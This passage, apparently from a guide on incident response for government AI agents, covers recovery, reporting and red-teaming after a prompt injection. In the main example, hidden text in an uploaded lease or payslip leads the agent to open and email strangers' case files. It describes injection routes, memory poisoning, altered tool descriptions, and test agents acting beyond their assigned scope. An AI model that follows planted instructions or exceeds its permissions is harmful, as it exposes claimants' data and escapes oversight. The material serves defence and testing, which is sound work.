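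Restoring the case database from last week's backup would remove the four false entries, but it would also erase a week of legitimate changes from about 2,000 applications. It's better to reverse the entries one at a time, using the logged values from before and after each change. If a caseworker has edited the same field since, a person has to decide which value is right.

Correcting a wrong entry doesn't change decisions already based on it, so a caseworker should decide the two refused claims again without the agent, pay any arrears and extend any appeal deadline that ran out because of the mistake. The file should record the error and its correction so that a later reviewer doesn't take the first refusal as evidence against the claimant. The agency must also find out where the wrong entry went, since the payments system or another public body may hold a copy.

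Some of this work falls to people who have never handled an incident. Saul notes in his abstract for the NIST workshop that recovery depends on the engineers and data scientists who know the model's history. They need to know before an incident that the response team will call on them.

### A test for restarting

Before the agent returns to full service, the team should attack the repaired system in a test copy many times. Suppose all n trials fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

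(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If no attack succeeds in n trials and n is large, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n. So 300 clean trials support a rate below about 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below about 0.1%. If the agency receives 1,000 hostile uploads a month, a 1% rate would still allow up to about ten successful attacks a month, and a 0.1% rate up to about one.

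The bound applies only to the attacks tested. If the team tries ten texts 30 times each and every attempt fails, the upper bound on the average success rate for those texts is about 1%, but the bound for any single text is about 10%. An attacker who rewrites the text after the restart may succeed much more often. The trials should include the original lease, reworded versions, and new texts by someone who knows about the repair and tries to defeat it. Wider red-teaming continues after the restart.

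One successful attack in n trials raises the upper bound on the success rate to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. The team should then find out why the attack worked, repair the system and start the count again. It must not rerun the same system until it gets a batch with no successful attacks. An agent with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a single batch of 300 trials, but a 40% chance of passing at least one batch in ten.

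The team should count attempted actions separately from completed ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that a refusal by the model is unreliable evidence when the model or its input may be compromised, but a refusal by separate access-control software still counts as evidence. If the agent tries to open a stranger's file in 5 of 300 trials and the database blocks all five, the access limits have held but the model can still be misled. In some trials, the team should plant the text in one session and check a later session, both after a restart and after restoring a backup, because either could bring the instruction back.

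The repaired agent must also still do its job, since an agent that rejected every lease would pass all the attack trials. To check this, the team can run 100 ordinary applications through it and have caseworkers compare the drafts with earlier ones.

### Returning permissions in stages

A clean test doesn't justify restoring all of the agent's permissions at once. The benefits agency could restore them in this order, running more trials before it restores those that could do more harm.

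| Stage | What the agent may do | Clean trials beforehand | Minimum time at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check for missing documents, with no search or email tool | None, since it has no access to other files | Until the clean-up is complete |
| 2 | Search the open case and draft letters | 300 | One week |
| 3 | Email landlords after a caseworker approves each message | 3,000 | Two weeks |
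| 4 | Email landlords whose addresses staff have verified, without approval | 3,000, with new attack texts | Until the next review |

At one minute each, 3,000 trials take 50 hours if run one after another, or two hours if 25 run at once. These numbers and periods are starting points, and an agency whose agent can make payments should require more.

Each stage needs a condition for returning to an earlier one. At the benefits agency, a single forbidden search would return the agent to stage 1 until someone has explained the search. Staff should also watch for the attacker's address, the reworded lease and any use of the old keys, because an attacker who succeeded once has good reason to try again.

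The system owner and the incident lead approve each step together. Lambros told the NIST workshop that recovery has to produce both a repaired system and evidence for the people who oversee it. The approval file should therefore contain the test results, the model and instruction versions, the list of rebuilt stores and the names of the people who signed.

The agent never regains permission to search every case file. It needs only the file on the caseworker's screen, and if it had been limited to that file, the doctored lease could not have exposed the other 60 people.

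## Whom to tell, and when

Cleaning up after the doctored lease takes weeks, but the benefits agency has to report the attack long before it knows everything that happened. If it is a US federal civilian agency, it must make its first report within one hour of identifying the incident. Later deadlines depend on how serious the incident is and whose data leaked, and other countries set their own deadlines. The runbook should list the deadlines in order and name someone other than the duty engineer to send each notice, since the engineer will still be containing the attack.

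### Federal deadlines in the United States

| Time limit | Whom to tell | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | CISA | The agency's central security team or IT department identifies an incident |
| 1 hour | CISA and OMB | The agency determines that the incident is major |
| 7 days | Congress and the agency's inspector general | The agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has occurred |
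| 30 days | Congress, in a supplementary report | The agency discovers a breach of personal data that is also a major incident |
| Without unreasonable delay | The people affected | No fixed start; the agency first assesses the risk to them |

The duty engineer confirmed at 14:05 that the agent had opened files unrelated to the application, so the report should reach CISA by 15:05. If the benefits agency is part of a larger department, the one-hour limit may formally start only when the department's central team hears of the incident. Staff should still count from 14:05, because a slow handover inside the department helps the attacker as much as a late report does.

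CISA requires seven items in the first report: the effect on services, the type of information affected, the resources needed to recover, the time of first detection, the number of systems, records and users affected, the network location, and a contact person. The reporting agency also includes the attack method, technical clues and countermeasures if it knows them. The report may use estimates but should contain no sensitive personal data. CISA replies within an hour with a tracking number and a risk rating.

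At 15:00 the benefits agency could report that its agent had emailed 60 people's files to an outside address, that staff had cut off its access, and that they suspected hidden text in an upload. When investigators later raise the number to 64, they should update the report. Young warns that poorly documented updates can hamper investigations of sophisticated attacks.

Officials may need longer to decide whether the incident is major, since the agent sent out 60 files but its account could open 400,000. If they decide it is, they have one hour to tell CISA and OMB and seven days to tell Congress. If a major incident involves personal data, the 30-day report has to explain how the breach happened, how many people it affected and when the agency will notify them.

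Under FISMA, agencies should also consult their inspectors general (independent watchdogs) and law enforcement about lesser incidents where appropriate, so the runbook should list which incidents qualify. If the inspector general opens a criminal investigation, the copies that staff made before the clean-up may become evidence.

The rules on privacy breaches come from a 2017 OMB memorandum, which Young reaffirmed. The senior privacy official assesses the risk of harm, and the agency head decides whether to notify people. Young's memorandum covers fiscal year 2025, so a federal agency should check for a newer one each time it updates the runbook.

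### State and local bodies, and two unsettled laws

Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. State and local bodies may do so voluntarily, but they have reporting duties under state law. Virginia requires public bodies to report incidents to a state intelligence centre within 24 hours, and New York gives municipalities 72 hours. Every state also has a breach-notification law, though deadlines vary and some laws treat public bodies differently from companies. Data-sharing agreements can add deadlines. For example, a state benefits office that receives federal tax records must report their exposure to the Internal Revenue Service within 24 hours.

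The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many organisations outside the federal government to report cyber incidents, but its final rule is not yet in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. The rule would give covered organisations 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

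CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered state and local governments that serve at least 50,000 people. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, so a city can't yet be sure whether the final rule will apply to it. It can still prepare to meet the 72-hour reporting limit.

The second unsettled law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies and state and local governments that share information about threats. According to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026), a stopgap keeps these protections in place only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. Rand Paul, chair of the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing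 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

If the 2015 Act lapses, it will still protect information that organisations shared beforehand. A state agency's lawyers would need to review anything the agency wanted to share afterwards, which could delay a warning by days. CISA has a separate programme that can protect voluntary reports about critical infrastructure from disclosure, but a state agency should find out in advance whether its reports would qualify. Federal agencies would still have to report to CISA if the Act lapsed.

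### Voluntary sharing through the JCDC

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how organisations can share information about attacks on AI through the JCDC, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. Sharing is voluntary and doesn't replace any legal duty, so a federal agency that emails the JCDC must still send its one-hour report. The playbook covers only cybersecurity, so concerns about unfair decisions or physical safety need other channels.

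Its checklist is long, but CISA accepts incomplete answers. It asks about:

- the event itself, including whether it was an incident, a failed attempt or mere scanning, and how confident the sender is
- how somebody detected it, with times, network addresses and file hashes
- the model's name, version and source, the software around it, and any agents or outside platforms in use
- the people affected, the information lost and the external systems the model could reach
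- the fixes tried so far and whether they worked
- the attacker's identity and methods, if known, with MITRE's labels where possible
- the adversarial prompt and the model's response

An organisation can email the checklist to the JCDC or use CISA's encrypted web form. JCDC members who use the form should also alert their contact by email.

Senders mark the information under the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels set how far recipients may share it. TLP:RED restricts it to the individuals who receive it. TLP:AMBER allows recipients to share it within their organisation and with clients who need to know, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the organisation. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community but not in public, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The labels depend on recipients' cooperation and don't encrypt anything. If the benefits agency marks a report RED, CISA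 can't use it to warn other agencies without asking first, so AMBER or GREEN is usually more useful.

CISA triages each report, then checks it, anonymises it and combines it with other information. Depending on what it finds, it may notify other victims, distribute ways to detect the attack, try to disrupt the attacker's infrastructure or publish an advisory. It may also pass information to companies, other levels of government and foreign partners, as far as the label allows.

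The legal protections are narrower than the checklist. CISA notes that the 2015 Act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", as the law defines them. Protected information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators may not use it for enforcement. A hidden instruction that defeats a safeguard probably counts as an indicator, but a general account of how the agency mismanaged its AI agent probably does not. The Act also requires senders to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat, including claimants' names in the agent's response.

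### A useful report on a prompt injection

Reports of ordinary intrusions often contain a malicious file's hash or the address of an attacker's server, which other organisations can block at once. A prompt injection may leave neither. The doctored payslip is an ordinary document, its hash changes if the applicant saves it again, and the upload may have come from a library computer. If the hidden line instructs the agent to put a stranger's details in the applicant's letter, the attack uses no outside server.

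Mascellino reports that CISA's revised form, released on 9 November, asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. "Hacking techniques" is probably the closest, but another agency can't do much with that answer, so the useful detail has to go in the written description. For the payslip, it might read as follows.

| Item | What the benefits agency writes |
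|---|---|
| Event | Confirmed incident. Hidden text in an uploaded payslip made an LLM agent open one unrelated claimant's file and copy details into a draft letter. |
| Route | Public upload form. The text was white on white, so the caseworker couldn't see it, but the extraction software picked it up. ATLAS AML.T0051.001, then AML.T0053. |
| Detection | At 10:42, an alert showed that the search account had opened a file outside the current case. |
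| System | The exact model and version, the product and its supplier, and the agent's tools. Its account could open 400,000 files. |
| Harm | One file opened. The caseworker stopped the letter. |
| How the text worked | It imitated a notice from the agency's own software and asked for a second claim. |
| Reliability | It worked in 8 of 100 replays, and in none of 100 after staff deleted the line. |
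| Fixes | A filter for the wording missed reworded copies. Limiting the account to the open case blocked every search for another file. |
| What others can look for | Text in uploads that matches the background colour, and sessions that search for a second claimant. |

The last row gives two patterns to use in place of the missing hash and address. Any agency with a similar product can search its logs for them, even if the attacker has rewritten the text. The replay figures take time to produce, so they belong in an update, not the first report.

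The exact hidden text and the agent's response should go in a separate attachment with a clear warning, since they could mislead an AI tool that summarises incoming reports. Keeping them separate also lets the sender label each part differently, such as TLP:GREEN for the description and TLP:AMBER for the hidden text.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law separates AI incidents, network security and personal data, and one attack can trigger all three sets of rules.

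| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time limit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | For benefits systems, from 2 December 2027 under a postponement that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 |
| EU NIS2 Directive, network security | Covered body to its national response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Since 18 October 2024, through national laws |
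| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisation responsible for the data to the data protection authority | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Since 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR | Organisation responsible for the data to the UK regulator | 72 hours, with the same exception | Since 1 January 2021 |

The AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The exposure of 60 claimants' files could qualify on the last ground, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

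The time limits in the table are maximums. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. An agency that uses another organization's system must tell the provider immediately, then the authority. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause. Containing the incident by cutting off the agent's access leaves its model and instructions intact, so it fits this rule better than hastily changing them.

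These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Since August 2025, the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An agency's model supplier may therefore have to report an attack before the agency's own high-risk duties begin.

NIS2 applies to central government bodies, with exceptions for areas such as national security and law enforcement, and each country decides whether to include local government. The bodies it covers must report only significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. In the United States, a single misdirected letter would have to be reported to CISA, but it would usually fall below the NIS2 threshold. It might still have to be reported under the GDPR if it contained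 another person's new address.

The United Kingdom relies on data protection law and its existing cybersecurity channels instead of a general AI statute. Public bodies can report attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre, which offers help but is not a regulator. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, sets reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours for essential services and many of their IT suppliers. It is aimed mainly at those operators, so a government department should look first to the UK GDPR and the government's own security policy.

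### The supplier and other users of the product

The agency should tell its suppliers about the attack within the first hour or two. The seller of the agent, the model's developer and the cloud host each need to know when the attack happened, which keys were affected and which model version was in use, but they don't need claimants' files to start investigating.

Suppliers must also notify the agency. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that coming US rules will require contractors to report cyber breaches within 72 hours. A federal agency has one hour to report an incident after identifying it, but if its supplier waits three days to notify it, the attacker gains that time before the agency's hour starts. The contract should therefore set a shorter limit for the supplier.

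Other agencies that use the same product are likely to have the same weakness. The supplier knows its customers, and CISA can contact victims. Young describes an inventory of federal agencies' cloud services, compiled from the government's cloud-approval programme. It could help find these agencies but may miss a model built into another product, so the affected agency should also call any counterparts it knows.

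Early private warnings matter more than complete ones. Suppose 50 agencies use the product and each has a 5% chance per week of receiving the same attack. During four weeks of silence, about nine of them would receive it:

50 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 9

Publishing the full text immediately could make matters worse. If copycats raised each agency's weekly chance of receiving the attack to 30%, 15 agencies would receive it in the first week, before many had changed their settings. Details of safeguards can also help attackers, as Nasr and colleagues found when they attacked the MELON defense.

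Secrecy also has drawbacks. Telling defenders about an attack doesn't help an attacker who already has the text, and the public has a legitimate interest in how an agency lost people's files. The benefits agency could warn the supplier, CISA and other users on the first day, then publish the cause, the harm and the fix once users have had time to act. It never has to publish the exact wording, since other defenders mainly need to know the route and the access that made the attack harmful. If the supplier won't fix the weakness, the agency should publish enough for other users to protect themselves.

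### The people whose data leaked

A US federal notice must explain what happened, what data was involved, how people can protect themselves, what the agency is doing and whom to contact. EU and UK rules require notice without undue delay if the breach is likely to put people at high risk. The benefits agency could write: "On Tuesday afternoon, someone tricked a computer program that helps our staff. It sent your lease and income details to an unknown email address." Claimants would learn much less from the phrase "AI security event".

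The agency should first phone anyone who might be in physical danger, because a letter could take three days. If someone is hiding from a former partner, staff need a safe number for them, since the number on file might reach the wrong person. For everyone else, a letter is usually best, with translations and a staffed phone line. A person should write and check every notice without using the affected agent.

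Two of the people whose tenancy details leaked were also refused housing support because of the agent's false entries. Their letters should include the new decision and any arrears as well as the breach notice. Applicants whose cases are only delayed need a different message. Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications* that CISA, the FBI and foreign partners have issued advice for service providers on communicating during outages.

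### The October practices and the criticism about victims

The October 2026 guide by NIST, NSA and CISA ends with three reporting practices: coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. All ten of its practices are voluntary.

On 3 December, Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticised the guide for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". This goes too far if it means that the guide ignores victims, because its reporting steps begin with affected parties. The guide is also mainly for developers and evaluators, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes the guide's particular focus on models that developers have not yet released and models with reduced safeguards. The guide is therefore not the obvious place for a victim's response plan.

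The criticism is stronger as a description of what victims still lack. They can't enforce voluntary practices, and they depend on a developer to tell them what its agent did. Services Australia didn't learn of the OpenAI agent's intrusion for 84 days. The guide's definition of a control incident also excludes harm caused mainly by prompt injection, so its main focus doesn't cover the 60 claimants in the lease attack.

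If someone else's AI agent attacks the benefits agency, the agency should treat it like any other intruder, start its own reporting clock and ask the developer in writing to preserve the agent's logs. The letter should also ask for a record of every action the agent took against the agency's systems, any data it copied and the names of everyone who has had access to that data. The runbook can include a draft of this letter and emergency contacts for the main AI developers.

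## How an agency probes its own agents and rehearses the response

A runbook that lists every deadline and telephone number can still fail the first time somebody uses it. Kathy Hsu argues in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that a completed assessment can't establish whether defences and response procedures will work together. The benefits agency can test this by red-teaming its own agent and rehearsing what staff do when an attack succeeds.

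### From attackers to tests

Planning starts with identifying who might attack. In a survey, Dehghantanha sorts attackers into five classes: outsiders with no special access, people who control content the agent reads, people who tamper with a supplier's component, insiders, and anyone who has taken over an outside service the agent trusts. Dehghantanha also distinguishes final goals, such as stealing data or money, from steps that only extend an attacker's reach. Planting an instruction in the agent's memory is one such step, and it needs a test because a theft may follow weeks later.

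For each attacker, the benefits agency can write down an input that person controls and an outcome to watch for.

| Who attacks, and why | Input they control | Test | The agent fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant looking for a former partner's address | Upload form | A lease with a hidden instruction that names an invented claimant | It requests that claimant's file |
| A fraudster who wants a higher payment | Upload form | The same payslip with and without planted text about income | The income in its note differs between the two |
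| A criminal group that wants files in bulk | Thousands of automated uploads | Many wordings of an instruction to email files | It tries to write to an address that staff haven't verified |
| A thief with a caseworker's login | Request window | Requests for files outside that caseworker's cases | It reveals anything from them |
| An insider who can edit the agency's rules | Shared folder behind the retrieval index | A planted passage, then an ordinary request a week later | The later session follows the passage |
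| An intruder at the supplier | Tool descriptions | An altered description | It sends data to a new destination |
| Someone who wants to halt the service | Upload form | Documents that prolong the agent's work | One application takes over ten minutes |

The team should settle the last column before testing begins. Two people may disagree about whether the agent "behaved unsafely", but both can count the searches and emails in the logs. The fraud test needs matched pairs of payslips because the agent can misstate someone's income without breaking any access rule.

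Each row also needs its own success rate, which CAISI recommends because an average hides differences in both likelihood and harm. In its tests, stealing a user's largest files succeeded less often than most of the other malicious tasks but would have done far more damage than sending a harmless email. Running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and serious.

Testers should find out which safeguard stopped an attack, too. Dehghantanha draws the route from planted text to harm as a graph and marks where a defence could break it. For the doctored lease, the software has to extract the hidden line, the model has to act on it, the database has to permit the search, and the caseworker has to miss the result. Suppose the chances are 90%, 5%, 100% and 60%, each assuming that the previous step has happened. The chance that the whole attack works is

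0.9 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.6 = 2.7%

Running the full attack a hundred times would produce about three successes and reveal little about why the other 97 attempts failed. Testing each step separately is quicker. An engineer can bypass the model and send a forbidden search directly from the agent's account. This shows that the database allows the search, and blocking it there reduces the attack's chance of success to zero, however easily the text misleads the model.

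### Rules for a safe test

The law firm ZwillGen argues that testing has to cover an agent's full design, including its tools, permissions, accumulated context and environment. A test copy of the benefits agent therefore needs the same model version, instructions and access rules as the live agent, and its memory needs to hold a few weeks of invented casework. Its mail system should be simulated.

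Most attacks belong on this copy. It can't reveal a permission that someone changed only on the live system, though, or whether the night engineer's phone rings. The agency also needs a few live tests, under written rules:

- The system owner, the model supplier and the cloud host agree in writing beforehand. Otherwise, a supplier that detects a stream of attack text may suspend the agency's key.
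- Testers use about 20 invented claimants whose postal addresses and bank accounts belong to the agency. The payment and statistics software ignores them.
- Testers stop at the first proof. One opened dummy file is enough to show that the agent can open others. They also limit themselves to, say, 20 uploads an hour so real applicants don't wait longer.
- Anyone can end the test by calling one number and giving an agreed phrase. Testers stop without waiting for a call if a real person's data appears, the service slows down or a real attack begins.
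- Testers register every document they plant and remove it afterwards from the case files, index and memory. If they forget one, the agency has poisoned its own system.

AI agents can carry out some of the testing. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems red-team an agent's controls before deployment, but they would use AI testers only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. ZwillGen's assessments support that limit, because agents given a high-level objective repeatedly acted in ways nobody had requested, sometimes outside their assigned parameters. The benefits agency should give an AI tester access only to the copy, with no network route to real case files. It should also have a stop switch that works without the tester's cooperation.

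Defenders need a way to recognise authorised tests. A test controller who takes no part in the response can keep a list of the test's file fingerprints, accounts and times. This is better than putting a special phrase in each test document, because an attacker who learns the phrase could use it to disguise an attack as a test, and the agent may react to it. The duty engineer contains a suspicious session first, then rings the controller, who answers only "ours" or "not ours". Anything missing from the list counts as an attack, even in the middle of a test. The controller needs a deputy, because a US federal agency may report its own exercise to CISA if nobody answers within an hour.

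### Should staff know about a test?

If staff know a test starts at ten on Tuesday, they will be at their desks with the runbook open. The agency then learns whether the procedure works, but not whether anyone would follow it at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. An unannounced test can reveal that nobody reads the overnight alerts, or that the incident lead and deputy take holidays in the same week.

Unannounced exercises can delay service to the public. If the engineer stops the live agent for half a day during one, about 75 applicants wait longer. Staff may also learn to dismiss alarms. If nine alarms in ten are tests, an engineer who assumes that every alarm is a test will usually be right, but will ignore the one real attack. Staff who feel tricked may also become less willing to report their own mistakes.

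An agency that has never rehearsed should begin with announced tests, since it will find plenty of faults without surprising anyone. Later, managers can tell staff to expect some unannounced tests during the year, without saying when. The controller and the service manager know the date. A surprise test should involve only a dummy claimant and end as soon as the engineer has cut off the agent's account, before anyone closes the upload form. Staff treat every alarm as real until the controller tells them otherwise, and managers keep the test results out of appraisals. A town hall with a single IT officer gains little from surprise tests, because everyone already knows who would take the call.

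### Four methods of finding weaknesses

Expert testers, automated attack generation, fixed test suites and outside researchers find different weaknesses.

| Method | What it covers well | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | Long attacks that use this agency's tools and procedures | Days or weeks of scarce specialists' time | Ideas outside the team's habits |
| Automated attack generation | Thousands of variations on an attack | Computing power, and an engineer to set it up | Harm that nobody told the program to look for |
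| Fixed test suite | Known attacks, repeated in the same way | Very little after set-up | New attacks, and tools the suite doesn't include |
| Outside researchers | Unexpected ideas from many people | Staff time to check reports, and any prizes | Internal routes they can't reach |

In CAISI's tests, an attack that experts tailored to one model worked about seven times as often as the best existing attack. An agency that tested that model only with a fixed suite of existing attacks would have badly underestimated its risk.

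Nasr and colleagues showed that automated searches for attacks do well against defences that look strong on standard tests, though the people in their online contest did better still. But the contest had hundreds of contestants, and an agency might hire only two testers, so automation may still be better value on a small budget.

Competitions can help an agency choose both its model and its test attacks. In the 13-model contest that CAISI helped analyse, resistance to attack didn't consistently match a model's general ability, so an agency can't rely on an ordinary performance ranking to choose a safe model. Later testing found families of "universal" attacks that often worked across models and scenarios. A test team can start with those and adapt them to its own agent.

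A fixed test suite can also miss an agent's most dangerous tool. tianpan.co's *Red-Teaming AI Agents* (2026) describes a financial agent that received a low risk score of 11 out of 100 on a standard suite, which had no test for the agent's withdrawal tool. Testers who first studied the agent's tools and database found that they could get it to move $440,000 across 88 wallets. This is a second-hand account on a personal blog, so it illustrates the problem but isn't strong evidence.

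Free test suites take work to adapt. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, and added tests of whether an agent can be made to run outside programs, steal data in bulk or send personalised phishing emails. CAISI has published the improved version, but the benefits agency would still have to add its own tools and invented claimants.

With a modest budget, the agency could run a fixed test suite on every release, run an automated search for attacks every month, and hire experts to test the agent before giving it a powerful new tool. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend working with independent evaluators, who have less stake in the agent passing than its developers do.

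### Why tests lose value and need repeating

Once a suite of test attacks is public, developers can train models on those attacks and tune filters to recognise them. Scores then improve faster than resistance to new attacks. Attackers can also read the suite and skip the attacks that no longer work. Old tests still reveal real weaknesses when a system fails them, but passing them becomes weaker evidence of security each year.

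The benefits agency can slow this decline by keeping part of its test suite secret from its developers and the supplier. Every three months, it could replace a quarter of the tests with attacks from its logs, recent competitions and other agencies' reports. It should keep some old tests to detect changes that bring back weaknesses it had already fixed.

Even a small release can create many new routes. Suppose the agent reads text from four outside sources and has three tools. That makes 12 combinations of a source and a tool, and a fourth tool raises the number to 16. If an attack needs two tools, such as search and email, the combinations double from 12 to 24. The amount of retesting depends on the change:

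- After a new model version or a change to the supplier's filters, the team reruns the whole suite and tries fresh attacks.
- After a change to the instructions, it tests every outcome the old wording guarded against, along with some ordinary applications.
- After adding a tool or widening a permission, it tries every outside source with that tool, alone and combined with others.
- After adding a data source, it tries to cause each harmful outcome through that source.
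- If nothing seems to have changed, it runs a sample every month, because a supplier may have altered something without notice.

The agency should repeat each attack many times. The 3/n rule for restarting a repaired agent also applies here, and again it covers only the attacks tested.

### Reports from outside researchers

A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how outsiders can report a security weakness and what they may do to look for one. A bug bounty also pays them. In 2020, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01 ordered federal civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies. A policy written for ordinary websites leaves researchers unsure whether it covers prompt injection.

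The policy should define its scope by the outcome of an attack. If the agency excluded prompt injection altogether because every model is vulnerable to it to some degree, it would lose reports about what the agent can reach, which is the part it can fix. But accepting every text that makes the model disobey would overwhelm staff with trivial reports, such as screenshots of rude replies.

| What the researcher shows | How the agency treats it |
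|---|---|
| Text in an upload makes the agent request another claimant's file | In scope, even if the database refuses |
| Planted text affects a later session | In scope |
| The agent acts without a required approval | In scope |
| The agent reveals a password or confidential instructions | In scope |
| The agent reveals instructions the agency would release on request | Out of scope |
| The agent gives an offensive or wrong answer in the researcher's own session | No bounty; the service team reviews it |
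| The researcher floods the service or deceives staff | Forbidden |

A screenshot is poor proof, because a model can generate a false account of opening a file, including made-up contents. The researcher should send the exact text, the time, the session number and the number of attempts, including failures. Staff can then look for the tool call in the logs. If the logs show the call, staff should accept the report even if a few replays fail.

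Payment should depend on a weakness's severity and cause. If 50 researchers find 50 wordings that exploit the same search account's excessive permissions, the agency has one weakness to fix. It can pay the first researcher, thank the others and add their wordings to its test suite.

A benefits agency needs to take particular care over legal protection, because a researcher may have to upload a false payslip under an invented name, which looks like attempted fraud. The agency can give registered researchers dummy claims on the test copy and state in the policy that using them is authorised. If researchers come across real personal data anyway, the policy should require them to stop, report it at once and keep no copy, and should protect those who comply. The agency still has to treat the exposure as an incident and meet its reporting deadlines.

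CISA's directive required agencies to promise not to pursue legal action over research they judge to be a good-faith effort to follow the policy. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges for good-faith security research. Neither commitment binds a state prosecutor, a foreign court or the company that supplies the model. The agency should get the supplier's written consent and list any systems it can't authorise researchers to test. It may ask researchers to delay publication while it makes repairs, for example by 90 days, but a permanent ban on publication would deter many of them.

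### Rehearsing the response

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident while a facilitator gives them updates. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes 60-minute role-plays that the investor In-Q-Tel runs as such exercises. In one, a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detector that officials are using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Brennen also wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. A rehearsal can test whether the public could tolerate the plan for that long.

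Agencies don't have to invent every scenario. According to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, teams at Google re-create real past incidents in a role-play they call the "Wheel of Misfortune". CISA (2024) offers an exercise manual for financial services, with blanks for the organisation's name and the date. The benefits agency could adapt that format to the doctored lease and run the exercise in 90 minutes.

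| Minute | News from the facilitator | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The search account has opened a file outside the current case | Whether the engineer acts without asking |
| 5 | The incident lead's phone is off | The list of deputies |
| 15 | A caller has found a stranger's income in her letter | Whether the helpline passes on the report |
| 30 | The supplier changed the model yesterday | Version records and emergency contacts |
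| 45 | The first count of affected people was wrong | Updates to CISA and to claimants |
| 60 | 150 applications are waiting, one from a family facing eviction | The rule for urgent cases |
| 75 | A manager wants the agent back before the weekend | The conditions for restarting |

The engineer should actually disable an account on the test copy while someone times it. People who only discuss a step tend to assume that it works, and they discover that a key is missing only when someone looks for it.

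In *Train as you fight*, West and Gologorsky (2026) report that their own exercises revealed internal and external contacts missing from the documented workflow. They recommend realistic practice that includes outside partners, but don't think teams need an exact replica of their network. A small agency can practise most decisions with a telephone, a printed runbook and a modest test system.

### The JCDC exercises of 2024, and later ones

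The first federal exercise with private companies on AI security incidents took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI specialists spent four hours working through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to CISA. They came from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and from agencies including the FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice.

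CISA kept the details of the exercise's three modules private at the time. FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, wanted experienced companies and newcomers to develop a common vocabulary. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).

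CISA used the second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, to test a draft of the JCDC playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The aims of the series included examining how companies respond to a multistage AI incident and finding out what information the government and industry need from each other. CISA has since published the first scenario, which other organisations can use as a starting point.

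About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, and CISA says their expertise shaped the final playbook, published in 2025. The playbook's long checklist of what information to share fits the exercises' focus on cooperation between organisations. An agency can use it to learn whom to call and what to tell them, but has to run its own rehearsals to find out whether a duty engineer can stop an AI agent at night.

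In September 2025, CISA's page listed no third exercise. Later events have covered related subjects. In July 2026, members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs 2026) describes a November exercise in Estonia in which participants practised offensive operations with AI agents. The policy institute RAND has run exercises in which people play senior White House advisers during an AI crisis. A benefits agency could borrow these formats but would need a scenario about its own agent.

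### Measuring readiness

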